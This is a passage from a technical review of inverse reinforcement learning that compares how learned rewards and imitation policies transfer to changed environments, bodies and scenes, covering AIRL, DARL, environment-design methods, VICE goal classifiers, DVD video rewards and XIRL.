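In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. With the same kind of reward, the damaged ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. The best gait for the undamaged ant is to run sideways, so copying the expert's movements would not have produced that crawl. GAIL's policy, nearly optimal on the healthy ant, did not move the damaged one forward at all.

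The comparison between the second and fourth rows is unequal because only the new policy practiced in the changed environment. The third row shows that this practice can't by itself explain the success of the state-only reward. The state-action reward came from the same algorithm and demonstrations, and a new policy was also trained on it in the changed environment, but that policy did about as badly as GAIL's frozen policy. In the maze, it still headed for the old opening, which was now blocked. Without the state-only restriction, then, a learned reward transferred no better than a policy, and IRL methods of the time did not normally impose that restriction.

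Fu and colleagues also tested an older adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories at once. It scored between −40 and −45 in both tests, with or without the restriction. We can learn little about transfer from these scores, because the method had failed on most tasks even when the environment stayed the same.

The success on the ant was also partial. The score of 130.3 is about 41% of what the same training algorithm achieved with the true reward. The learned reward closed about half the gap between the frozen policy's score and the score achieved with the true reward.

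Even 315.5 may be far below the score a damaged ant can reach. Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on the true reward in the same environments using soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer algorithm that reuses old experience. That policy scored 1,089 on the damaged ant, averaged over ten runs. If the scoring was the same, the policy trained on the learned reward got about 12% of that. Some of the shortfall may come from trust region policy optimization, the older training algorithm that Fu and colleagues used, since it also limited the policy trained on the true reward.

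### What the restriction costs before anything changes

Fu and colleagues also compared both versions of AIRL in unchanged environments, with 50 demonstrations per task. On the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the state-action version 1839.8. The expert scored 1811.2 and a random policy −988.4, so the state-only version covered about two thirds of the gap between random and expert. Its disadvantage was smaller on the undamaged ant (1089.3 against 1238.6) and slight on a swimming robot and a pendulum.

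A state-only reward is likely to reduce performance somewhat because it can't penalize the effort of an action. Two ways of reaching the same state earn the same reward, even if one of them wears out the motors. An engineer therefore has to decide during training whether to accept lower performance now to prepare for a change in the environment or the robot that may never happen.

Whether a state-only reward worsens imitation seems to depend on the training algorithm, however. When Arnob rebuilt AIRL around SAC, he got the best imitation from a state-only reward, used directly without the entropy term, though he compared the options on only one task with one random seed. This version matched or beat a leading imitation method on four simulated robots.

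His reward was state-only, like the successful one in the original tests, but its transfer results were worse. In the changed maze the agent reached the goal, with large differences between runs. On the damaged ant the method failed. Arnob then replaced the policy with a blend of several smaller policies, which made the maze results steadier when he used eight of them but did not rescue the ant. He suspected that the particular leg lengths in the ant test had favoured the original experiment, and he declined to conclude that his method could never pass it. (The disabled joints are about 150 times harder to move than the others.)

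### A reward that has forgotten what beginners do

An adversarial reward can also fail because of the policy trained alongside it. As that policy improves, the classifier trains on better and better behaviour and may lose its ability to recognize the poor behaviour that a new policy starts with. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues mixed transitions from the previous 20 rounds into the classifier's training data, which they expected to help only somewhat.

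*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* measured the effect on the Half-Cheetah by saving GAIL's classifier every five rounds and applying each saved copy to behaviour of varying quality. The early classifiers correctly classified poor behaviour as the learner's. The final ones did not, and they gave it higher rewards than good behaviour. Training a new policy on the final classifier would therefore reward it for continuing to behave poorly.

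Their method, DARL, therefore keeps the saved classifiers and averages their rewards. To deal with the dynamics, it still lets the reward depend on the action, but two separate encoders compress the state and the action before the classifier receives them. Another network is trained to predict the next state from the compressed version, and the more accurate its predictions are, the more the encoders are penalized. The classifier then has little information about where an action leads, which it would need to build the old dynamics into the reward.

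The tests used four simulated robots and changed gravity each episode to one of 20 values between roughly half and nearly twice normal. One measure was how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether a training update had made the policy better or worse. DARL's reward agreed with the true one in 91% to 94% of updates, depending on the robot, compared with 29% to 61% for state-only AIRL and 24% to 53% for state-action AIRL. Guessing would give about half. Each reward was judged on the policies it had produced, so the methods weren't compared on the same behaviour. DARL also averaged up to 100 classifiers, while the AIRL methods had to use their last one.

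Under changed gravity, policies trained on DARL's reward came close to those trained on the true reward, and sometimes learned faster. They did at least as well as GAIL's policy transferred without retraining. This is a weak test, since GAIL's policy had no practice under the new gravity, but AIRL and the other adversarial methods failed to train a working policy at all. So AIRL's success with a blocked maze and a crippled ant didn't carry over even to a change in gravity.

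DARL's encoder penalty needs careful tuning. With no penalty, the Half-Cheetah learned well under normal gravity but learned nothing when gravity varied. With too large a penalty, the encoders discarded information the reward needed. Results in the original environment don't reveal the first problem, so an engineer would have to tune the penalty in changed environments where the true reward is available.

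Even a change of starting point can cause problems for a learned reward. *BC-IRL* (2023) used a task in which a dot has to reach the centre of a plane, in one version with an obstacle in the way. It trained new policies from scratch on rewards from AIRL and several related methods, then started the dot in places that the training had not covered. These policies ended up further from the goal than policies trained on BC-IRL's own reward, which is fitted by checking whether a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations. The rewards from AIRL and the related methods had only been fitted where the expert and the learner went.

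### The 2024 re-examinations

In 2024, two papers from overlapping teams argued that failures attributed to AIRL were caused by the algorithms used inside it. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the maze and ant tests, using either SAC or proximal policy optimization (PPO) at each stage. PPO learns only from experience collected by the current policy. They added two more complicated mazes and an ant with legs twice as long, for a total of five transfers.

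Rewards learned with PPO and then used to train SAC in the new environment worked in all five environments, with performance close to that of SAC trained on the true reward. Six snapshots of the reward from late in training, for both the maze and the ant, all transferred well, so the result was not due to a lucky choice of snapshot. Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly whichever algorithm was then trained on them. This fits Arnob's failure on the ant and suggests that much of the gap between 130.3 and 315.5 came from how the original experiment was run.

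In unchanged environments, the SAC version of AIRL imitated the expert faster and better than the PPO version on four simulated robots, but its reward was less transferable. An engineer therefore can't judge whether a reward will transfer by how well the policy trained alongside it performs.

Why SAC spoils the reward is less clear. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to SAC's entropy bonus, which in their derivation leaves a trace of the expert's old policy in the reward. But the reward that AIRL passes to any algorithm already contains an entropy term, $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, and Fu and colleagues used an explicit entropy bonus in the runs where the reward transferred. The second paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), instead attributes the problem to SAC's use of experience collected by older policies, which makes its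 updates noisier. Neither paper tests its explanation separately from the other.

Both papers also try to repair the theorem. In a three-state example from Zhang, Liu and colleagues, an agent in the middle state moves to the left end, moves to the right end or stays put, each with probability one third, and it can never leave either end. All three states are linked, so the decomposability condition holds. But chance alone decides where the agent goes, so we can't infer from its behaviour which end it prefers. The original proof doesn't account for this because it treats every possible next state as one the agent could choose.

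Their replacement uses the matrix $P$ of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and requires

$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |\mathcal S| - 1$$

This excludes the example but not similar cases. Suppose the agent moves at random among all the states, whatever it does. The matrix normally has the required rank, yet every reward fits the behaviour. Averaging over the expert's actions removes the differences between actions, which are all that behaviour can reveal about a reward.

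Zhang, Zhou and Zhou prove that a large transition matrix with random entries almost certainly meets the rank condition, and they conclude that the limits on transfer don't come from AIRL itself. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the condition doesn't guarantee that the reward is identifiable. Also, in their random matrices almost every state can lead to almost every other, whereas an agent in a maze can only step to a neighbouring spot. The five successful transfers are still evidence, but only about maze and ant tasks, where the goal can be written as a function of the state.

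## Learning one reward from demonstrations in several environments

AIRL deals with ambiguous rewards by making the reward depend on the state alone. Another option, in line with the two-expert theorems, is to collect demonstrations in more than one environment. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics lab, which can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. It is therefore worth choosing carefully which environments the operator demonstrates in.

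### Choosing mazes for the expert

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a grid maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava. In a fixed maze the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so even a thousand demonstrations reveal nothing about the other two. Their method keeps a range of rewards that fit the demonstrations so far and picks the next maze by solving

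$$\max_{P}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{r}\big[V_P^{*}(r) - V_P^{\pi}(r)\big]$$

For each candidate maze $P$, the inner part finds the policy with the smallest average loss over the plausible rewards $r$. The rule then picks the maze where this smallest loss is largest, because not knowing the reward hurts performance most there. After three mazes with two demonstrations each, the method had located all three goals and nearly all the lava. Random mazes revealed less, and some had no route to any goal.

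For larger tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues extended AIRL to learn one state-only reward for all environments, with a separate shaping term for each. Every method got 50 demonstrations. Some spread them over 5 of 20 available environments (10 in the maze), and the others used only the standard environment. The tests took place in ten new environments with different walls, bodies or gravity. A random policy scores 0 and the expert 100:

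| What the method learned, and where | Maze | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward, standard environment (AIRL) | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Policy, random environments (RIME) | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 |
| Policy, standard environment (GAIL) | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| Policy, standard environment (cloning) | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

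A new policy was trained on each learned reward in every test environment, while the imitation policies got no further training. Still, on the Swimmer, the two imitation policies from the standard environment beat every policy trained on a learned reward. Apparently, the Swimmer's best movements hardly depend on gravity or body shape, so learning a reward first only added errors.

RIME, which trains a single policy to imitate experts in several environments, matched the learned rewards on the Hopper and failed elsewhere. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that their environments differed more from one another than those in RIME's original study. That study, *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, included a test on the ant in which RIME was trained at only two levels of gravity. At gravity levels between those two, its policy outperformed the best result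 of a GAIL policy specialized in one environment.

Choosing the environments helped in the maze and on the Swimmer. On the Hopper and the Half-Cheetah, random environments did slightly better than chosen ones, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the benefit there came only from having varied environments.

### A thousand unseen environments

Villin and colleagues ran a similar comparison in worlds small enough to solve exactly, with 20 states, 5 actions and a separate reward for each of the 100 combinations. Each training set contained 10 environments with the same reward and different dynamics. The learner received 100 expert trajectories of 100 steps each. It either spread them over the set or took them all from one environment picked at random. Villin and colleagues then tested the result in 1,000 new environments and recorded the largest loss in any of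 them, the worst-case suboptimality:

$$\max_{P}\ \text{SubOpt}(\hat r, P)$$

The new test environments also differed in that the outcomes of actions were random, whereas in training every action had a fixed outcome.

The results depended heavily on how much the training environments differed. When they were equivalent, meaning that a reward learned in one transfers perfectly to the others, all methods did about equally well across the training set, whether they copied the expert or inferred the reward. The table gives the worst losses in the unseen environments, in hundredths of a unit of return, for two more varied kinds of training set. In "uniformly diverse" sets, all pairs of environments differ to a similar degree. In "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments resemble each other and others are unlike the rest.

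| What the method learned, and where | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, one environment (cloning) | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Policy, several environments (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward, environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, chosen by the 2022 rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward, in turn at first, then chosen by information gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
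| Reward, chosen by information gain throughout | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With one training environment, the cloned policy beat the learned reward on both kinds of set, by margins many times the standard error. This happened even though the test favoured the reward, since only the reward learner could make a new plan using exact knowledge of the new dynamics.

The likely reason is that one environment leaves part of the reward undetermined, and the two methods handle that part differently. The reward-learning algorithm starts from zero everywhere and updates the reward only in directions that its training environments determine, so the undetermined part stays at zero. The cloned policy acts like an agent with the entangled reward $\lambda \log \pi$, which reproduces the old action probabilities under any dynamics. Neither approach to the undetermined part is based on evidence about the goal. Repeating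 the old behaviour may have been the better guess here because each action's immediate reward was the same in every environment, and the old probabilities partly reflect that reward.

The reward AIRL learned from a single environment had beaten cloning in three of the four tests by Kleine Buening and colleagues. That reward depends only on the state, which rules out many other rewards that would fit the demonstrations and probably explains part of the difference. GAIL's poor results fit the earlier finding that its classifier makes a bad reward, since Villin and colleagues appear to have trained new policies on the classifier's output.

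With several training environments, learned rewards did better than RIME on both kinds of set. But the best reward learner's lead over RIME combines three advantages: a stored reward, planning in each new environment, and better-chosen demonstrations. RIME wasn't trained on the demonstrations that the best reward learner selected, so the table can't show how much a policy would gain from them.

The losses are also small in absolute terms. Villin and colleagues scaled the 100 rewards to average at most 0.1, so an agent choosing among them evenly would collect up to about 10 units over 100 steps. Cloning's worst loss on the uniformly diverse sets was 0.15 units.

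The label "uniformly diverse" is somewhat misleading. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour related transfer from two experts to the second angle between the subspaces of rewards that are invisible in each environment. Villin and colleagues searched for sets with an angle of 45 degrees, but the sets they found averaged about 2 degrees. Two such environments would barely identify a reward, but ten together can identify one even if no pair can, just as any two of a floor and two adjoining walls share a whole line, while all three share only the corner.

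The arbitrarily diverse sets had much larger angles, about 33 degrees on average, but every method did worse on them. One possible reason is that the search used to build these sets repeatedly redirected transitions to the starting state, which may have left some states that the expert rarely or never visited.

### How the learner picks the next environment

The selection rule needs a measure of how much an environment would reveal. Let $\theta$ be the list of reward values to estimate. Villin and colleagues use the curvature of the optimal value,

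$$H_P = \nabla_\theta^2 V_P^{*}(\theta)$$

A direction $v$ is a pattern of changes to the rewards, and $v^\top H_P v$ measures how strongly the best policy in $P$ responds to it. A few demonstrations are enough to estimate the reward in a direction with a strong response, but no number of demonstrations in $P$ will help if the response is zero. Directions with zero response include potential shaping and changes to the rewards of states that the agent can't reach.

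Adding up the matrices of all the environments used so far gives $H_k$, the information after $k$ rounds. The information gain of an environment can be written as

$$g_k(P) = \max_v \frac{v^\top H_P\, v}{v^\top H_k\, v}$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions about which the learner already has some information. The gain is large if the best behaviour in $P$ depends heavily on a part of the reward that the learner knows little about. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the estimate is roughly right, the loss in $P$ is at most proportional to $g_k(P)$. The environment with the largest gain is therefore both the one where the current reward might fail worst and the one where a demonstration would teach most, so the learner asks for its next demonstration there. (The experiments used a variant that combines the gains in all directions instead of taking only the largest.)

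On the uniformly diverse sets, this rule selected the environments almost in turn, so it gained little there. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, it mostly selected the most isolated environment and those that had the most in common with the rest.

The curvature depends on the unknown reward, so early choices rest on a poor estimate. The theory therefore requires a warm-up in which the learner cycles through the environments. In practice, using a third of the demonstrations for this warm-up raised the worst loss across the arbitrarily diverse training sets by roughly 15%, and continuing to cycle until the end about tripled it.

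### The error that more demonstrations cannot remove

For a new environment $P$, after a total of $N$ expert trajectories, Villin and colleagues prove a bound of the form

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat r, P) \;\lesssim\; \frac{d_\star\, d_U}{N} \;+\; g_\perp(P)\, B^2$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. In the first term, $d_U$ counts the independent reward directions that at least one training environment reveals, and $d_\star$ is a related number that also allows for randomness in the recordings. This term halves when the number of trajectories doubles.

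The second term doesn't contain $N$. $B$ is an upper bound on the size of the true reward, and $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly the best behaviour in $P$ depends on reward directions that no training environment reveals. Suppose an observer has watched a driver only in towns without a ferry. By watching more trips in those towns, the observer can learn her taste in streets more precisely, but not what she thinks of ferries. This gap is harmless in a new town without a ferry, but it may lead to a poor choice of route in a town where the ferry is the shortest way to the harbour. Choosing well among the available towns reduces only the first term, and reducing the second requires adding a town with a ferry.

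Villin and colleagues attribute the poor results of single-environment rewards to this bias. The bias also means that a learned reward transfers only to environments whose demands already appeared in the training environments.

The first term doesn't depend on the number of available environments, whereas the corresponding guarantee for taking turns gets worse with each redundant one. This favours active choice only if there are more environments than revealed reward directions. That was probably not the case in the experiments, which used 10 environments for up to 100 directions in the random worlds and 100 environments for up to 245 directions in the mazes described next. The measured gains from active choice therefore exceeded what the theorem guarantees.

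### Learning from mazes with no solution

In the second experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes on a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The expert earned a reward for waiting in any of three goal cells, each with a different value. Without a warm-up, active choice reached the same worst-case loss with 20 trajectories as taking turns did with 100. The two-phase version caught up after about 60. Villin and colleagues measured this loss over the same 100 mazes. Since 20 trajectories cover at most 20 mazes, the reward had to transfer to at least 80 mazes without demonstrations.

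In roughly a third of the mazes, walls cut off every goal, and the active rule often chose these mazes. If the goals are out of reach and the rest of the maze is open, the expert wanders evenly. The learner can then conclude that all reachable cells are equally good, which rules out many false rewards at once. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes yield no information, and their selection rule avoids them because no policy can lose reward where none can be earned.

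The two positions make different assumptions about the expert. The expert wanders evenly because the theory assumes entropy regularization, which gives it a bonus for acting randomly, and the learner knows the size of that bonus. A person in a maze without an exit might sit down instead. Villin and colleagues extended their theory to experts who are slightly mistaken about the goal or more random than the learner assumes. This adds a term to the bound that is proportional to the expert's own loss, and more demonstrations can't remove it either. The theory still doesn't cover strictly optimal experts.

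The learner also has to see some behaviour before it can choose mazes well. A version that chose all the mazes in advance did worse than one that alternated between choosing a maze and observing behaviour in it.

### Fitting the reward with the target environment in view

In all of these tests, the planner knew the new dynamics or could practise in a simulator. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that has expert demonstrations from the old environment (the source) but only recordings from the new one (the target). Its plan can go wrong because it misjudges where actions lead in the target or because it estimated the reward wrongly from the source.

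The obvious method is modular: estimate the reward, freeze it, and plan in the target. The reward comes from an equation that links the expert's action probabilities to values in the source. With limited data and imperfect optimization, the fitted solution doesn't satisfy that equation exactly. To a first approximation, the error that enters the target's equation is

$$\text{modular: } e_{\text{source}} + e_{\text{fit}} + e_{\text{target}} \qquad\qquad \text{coupled: } e_{\text{source}} + e_{\text{target}}$$

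Here $e_{\text{source}}$ and $e_{\text{target}}$ come from misjudging the dynamics of the source and target environments, and $e_{\text{fit}}$ is the effect of the residual in the source equation. A modular planner treats that residual as if it were part of what the expert wants.

The coupled method solves the source and target equations together. Hao and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a correction to the target equation, equal to the change in reward that the leftover causes but with the opposite sign, so small fitting errors cancel. Coupling does not reduce $e_{\text{source}}$, and the joint problem is larger, so they don't claim that it does better on every finite dataset.

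They tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 actions, the combinations of giving or withholding antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The learner had 2,500 expert episodes from the source and 25,000 ordinary ones from a slightly altered target. In the setting where the target policy was least random, coupling cut the mean squared error of the estimated state values, which forecast how well a treatment plan would do, from 83.38 to 6.739. The loss from following the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

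The forecast could improve even when the recovered reward became less accurate. In one variant, which started from the modular solution and then corrected it jointly, the error of the recovered reward rose from 5.632 to 18.62, while the error of the state values fell to 6.415. For a given target, it matters only that the reward is right about the decisions that arise there. The better method needs data from the target while it is learning the reward, which weakens the idea that a reward can be learned once and used anywhere.

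The experiment didn't test whether a learned reward generalizes better than an imitation policy, because it included no imitation policy. It also removed by assumption the ambiguity that caused the bias in the previous bound. Hao and colleagues fixed in advance the reward for giving no treatment, which left only one reward that fits the expert. They scored the policies on this reward and used the simulator's measure of patient outcomes only to create the expert.

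### Larger problems

The guarantees of Villin and colleagues cover finite sets of small environments, with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their experiments used one feature for each combination of state and action, so any reward could be written this way. In a larger problem, someone would have to supply the features, and the method would still have to compute an optimal policy for every training environment each time it adjusted the reward. Villin and colleagues suggest taking features from a neural network but leave this to future work.

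Demonstrations from several people can also fill gaps in each person's data. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) learn a separate reward for each of many agents in the same environment. They assume that the agents' action preferences are different mixtures of a few shared patterns, so one agent's behaviour helps to infer what another would do in states it never visited. In a simulated recommender system, they increasingly withheld each user's favourite genre and compared predicted behaviour with the best possible behaviour.

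Cloning was competitive when nothing changed but got worse as the change grew. The score of rewards learned from one user at a time also fell, by about 17 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the percentage of time a user spent in states missing from that user's own demonstrations. The score of the pooled rewards showed no clear decline. Here too, the planner knew the new dynamics exactly.

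With simulated robots, current methods still need data from the target environment. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) trains neural networks on demonstrations with various dynamics and goals, then tests them on a combination of dynamics and goal that did not occur in training. One network represents the dynamics and another the goal, and the reward measures how closely the learner's states resemble the expert's in both respects. The learner also gets some of the expert's states from the target environment, normally 20% of one trajectory.

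With that help, ConTraIRL reached 93% to 97% of the expert's return on four robots. A rival method that matches the expert's behaviour without learning an explicit reward reached 88% to 90%, so most of the success didn't depend on learning a reward. On the Half-Cheetah, ConTraIRL's score fell from 95% to 53% when Gui and colleagues halved the number of target states, and to 27% when they halved it again. With no target states, ConTraIRL and the three rival methods all scored between 3% and 6%.

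## Robot goal classifiers and video rewards in new scenes and on new bodies

Most of the learned rewards described so far took exact measurements as input, such as joint angles or a position in a maze. A robot in a kitchen often has only a camera, so its reward has to come from images.

The simplest reward of this kind comes from a goal classifier, trained on photographs of the finished task, say a mug standing on its coaster, and of the unfinished one. The reward is the logarithm of its output:

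$$r(s) = \log p(\text{success} \mid s)$$

An image with a 99% success probability receives a reward of −0.01, and one with a 1% probability receives −4.6. The probability often rises gradually as the mug approaches the coaster, so the robot gets some guidance before it first succeeds. Behavioural cloning can't learn from the photographs because they contain no actions to copy.

### Images that the classifier wrongly accepts

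Training a policy on a goal classifier causes optimization shift even if the scene never changes. For example, if the arm covers the coaster in a way that the classifier scores as a success, the robot learns to hold its arm there.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, measured how much harm this shift does. They trained a classifier on success states and an equal number of states from a policy that moved at random, then left it fixed. A simulated four-legged ant had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. After training on this reward, the ant ended up an average of 2.71 metres from the goal when the objective was to succeed at every step, and 3.93 metres away, farther than where it started, when the objective was to succeed at least once.

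Their remedy, called VICE, keeps training the classifier while the policy learns. After every round, VICE adds the states the policy just visited to the training data as examples of failure. If the policy has found an image that the classifier wrongly accepts, that image now counts as a failure, so its score drops and the policy has to search for other states. The classifier has the same form as AIRL's but needs only examples of the outcome instead of full demonstrations.

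With VICE, the ant ended up about 0.6 metres from the goal under either objective. Policies trained on the true success signal ended up 1.61 and 1.01 metres away, though those runs varied widely. That signal was 1 inside the goal region and 0 everywhere else, so it gave the ant no guidance on the way there.

VICE needed many examples, including 10,000 success states for a simulated arm that pushes an object. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, used only 80 photographs per task on a real robot arm, but also asked a person for labels during training. At fixed intervals, the system shows the person the image that the classifier rated most likely to be a success since the last question, and the person labels it as a success or a failure. This worked better than asking about the images that the classifier was least sure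 of. The policy is trained to get high scores, so the errors that matter are failures that the classifier accepts as successes, and these occur only among high-scoring images.

The robot practised each task for between 90 minutes and 4 hours, and the person answered 25 to 75 questions. Singh and colleagues then tested each policy ten times:

| Classifier used as the reward | Mug onto coaster | Cloth over box | Book into shelf |
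|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the policy's own states as failures (VICE) | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| With a person's labels | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| With both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### A classifier fitted to one policy's mistakes

Both teams trained and tested their robots in the same scene. They showed that a goal classifier can be made to withstand optimization there, but they did not test the finished classifier in another scene or with another policy.

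The added failures come from situations that one policy reached, so a detector trained on them may well make more errors with a new policy or in a new scene. A new policy will make other mistakes, and even the same mistakes will look different on camera in another kitchen. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, that a success detector can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover.

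VICE also labels everything the policy does as a failure, even when the policy succeeds. This does little harm during training, because the success photographs pull the score of such images back up. But the label depends on where an image came from, not on what it shows. This can lead to a classifier that scores poor behaviour above good behaviour, as GAIL's did by the end of training in the earlier Half-Cheetah tests. Singh and colleagues reduce the risk by drawing the failures from all of the robot's stored experience, including its clumsy first attempts. A person's labels don't have this weakness, because the person judges whether the mug reached the coaster, regardless of which policy pushed it.

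An engineer who moves the robot to another kitchen would therefore probably have to take new photographs, collect new failures and find someone to answer another few dozen questions. The procedure transfers more than the classifier does. Singh and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their method, which learns each task separately without using what the tasks have in common.

### Training the reward on videos of people

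The other option is to train the reward on such varied scenes that a new one resembles some of them. Few labs have robot recordings from hundreds of kitchens, but videos of people doing things with their hands are plentiful. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, used them to train a classifier called DVD, which takes two videos and estimates the probability $R$ that both show the same task. Training raises

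$$\mathbb E\big[\log R(d, d') + \log\big(1 - R(d, d'')\big)\big]$$

where $d$ and $d'$ show the same task and $d''$ shows a different one. Each video can show a person or a robot, so to do well the classifier has to ignore whether a hand or a gripper closes the drawer. The human videos came from a public collection of about 220,000 clips of 174 everyday actions. The robot videos covered three tasks, with 120 recordings of each.

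To use DVD, a person supplies one video of the wanted task. The robot then plans in three steps:

1. A video-prediction model takes the current camera image and predicts what the camera would see after each of 100 random sequences of actions.
2. DVD compares every predicted video with the person's video.
3. The robot carries out one of the five sequences with the highest scores, chosen at random.

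Chen and colleagues first tested DVD in altered scenes. A simulated arm had to close a drawer, turn a tap and push a cup with new colours, then with a new camera angle as well, and finally with the objects also rearranged. Half of the robot's training videos already came from a rearranged version of the original scene. Training DVD on human videos as well as robot videos raised the success rate by roughly 20 percentage points on average. DVD also did better than a cloned policy that received the same kind of instruction video and had trained on the robot recordings and their actions.

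In a second experiment, the scene stayed the same and the three tasks were new to the classifier. Chance levels differ between the tasks, so the success rates of random actions matter here:

| Method | Close drawer | Turn tap | Push cup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 20% | 9% | 32% | 20% |
| Cloned policy | 0% | 45% | 1% | 15% |
| DVD, robot videos only | 67% | 1% | 30% | 33% |
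| DVD, plus 3 human tasks | 66% | 19% | 40% | 42% |
| DVD, plus 6 human tasks | 59% | 17% | 56% | 44% |
| DVD, plus 9 human tasks | 58% | 53% | 55% | 55% |
| DVD, plus 12 human tasks | 32% | 49% | 57% | 46% |

The cloned policy did worse than random actions because it ignored the instruction video and always made roughly the same movement, which sometimes turned the tap.

The 40-point gap between the cloned policy and the best version of DVD has more than one cause. For each simulated scene, including the test scenes, Chen and colleagues trained the video-prediction model on 10,000 episodes of random movement recorded in that scene. The planner could therefore predict how a new scene would respond to the robot's actions, while the cloned policy was trained without any data from that scene. The rise from 15% with cloning to 33% with DVD trained only on robot videos combines the effect of this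 extra data with the effect of using a reward.

The comparison between 33% and 55% is cleaner because both versions used the same planner and prediction model and differed only in the human videos. However, this result comes from the nine-task setting, the best of four, and the gains in the other three were between 9 and 13 points.

The extra data from the test scenes also can't explain the whole advantage over cloning when the scene changed, because the planner still needed a reward that worked in the new scene. Chen and colleagues gave the same planner a reward from Concept2Robot, an older method whose classifier was trained on human videos but no robot videos. With that reward, the planner scored about 20 points or more lower on average than it did with DVD.

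The tasks in the second experiment were not entirely new to DVD. Its frozen first stage, which turns a video into a list of numbers, had been pre-trained on the entire human collection, including clips of people closing and pushing things. Only the later layers were trained without examples of the test tasks. The cloned policy used the same first stage, so the comparison between the two is still fair in this respect.

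On a real arm, the training scene contained a file cabinet and the test scene a toy kitchen. When training included human videos of six tasks, the robot closed the kitchen door in 13 of 20 attempts and pushed a tissue box in an untrained direction in 14 of 20. With robot videos only, it closed the door 5 times and pushed the box correctly 6 to 8 times, depending on whether a person or a robot gave the demonstration. Random actions succeeded 5 times on each task. Adding more human tasks did not improve the results. As before, the prediction model had additional training on 21,000 frames from the toy kitchen, and there was no cloned policy for comparison.

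The human videos helped the reward because a reward can be trained on them directly. They contain no robot actions, so a cloned policy can't learn from them how to move, and the cloned policy tested here could not use human videos of any task that lacked robot recordings. At least part of DVD's advantage therefore comes from access to more data. It doesn't follow that a reward would generalize better than a policy trained on the same data.

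The planner's search for images that the classifier would wrongly accept was also weak. It picked at random among the best 5 of 100 random sequences, whereas the fixed classifiers of Singh and colleagues failed under hours of training. DVD might have worked less well as the reward for a policy trained by trial and error.

### A reward for a body that was not in the videos

In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) trained policies by trial and error and changed the robot's body instead of the scene. A simulated agent, viewed from above, has to sweep three blocks into a pink zone. Three of the agents are sticks of different lengths, and the fourth is a round gripper with two fingers. The longest stick can push all the blocks at once, while the gripper often has to fetch them one by one, and the gripper's demonstrations took more than twice as long on average.

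For each of the four bodies, Zakka and colleagues learned a reward from videos of the other three, with 1,000 demonstrations per body, and used that reward to train the fourth.

Because the bodies work at different speeds, the method can't assume that the fiftieth frame of one video matches the fiftieth of another. It trains a network $\phi$ that turns each image into a list of 32 numbers, and it finds matching moments by going back and forth. Take a frame from one video, find the most similar moment in a second video, then find the moment in the first video that is most similar to that. If the round trip ends on a different frame from where it began, training adjusts the network to reduce the difference. A frame with two blocks in the zone should lead to a frame with two blocks in the zone, whoever swept them there. The reward is then the negative distance to the goal,

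$$r(s) = -\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the average of $\phi$ over the last frames of all the videos and $\kappa$ sets the scale.

On all four unseen bodies, policies learned the task faster with this reward than with three other learned rewards. One of the three was a goal classifier trained to label the last frame of each video a success and earlier frames failures. These labels give the classifier little basis for scoring two swept blocks above none, whereas the distance to the goal shrinks with each block swept.

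Agents trained with XIRL's reward also learned as fast as or faster than agents trained with the true reward. The true reward was the share of blocks inside the zone, so it stayed at zero until the first block arrived. As with VICE, any advantage over the true reward comes from giving guidance earlier, not from measuring the goal more accurately.

These tests did not include a transferred policy. Direct transfer would not have worked for the gripper, which takes a command for its fingers as well as the sticks' two commands, for moving and turning. But the three sticks share the same commands and the same 16 input measurements, so Zakka and colleagues could have run the medium stick's policy on the long stick or used it as a starting point for further training. The videos leave out the actions, so a policy could not be cloned from them, but the experimenters had trained the demonstrators themselves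 and so had their policies.

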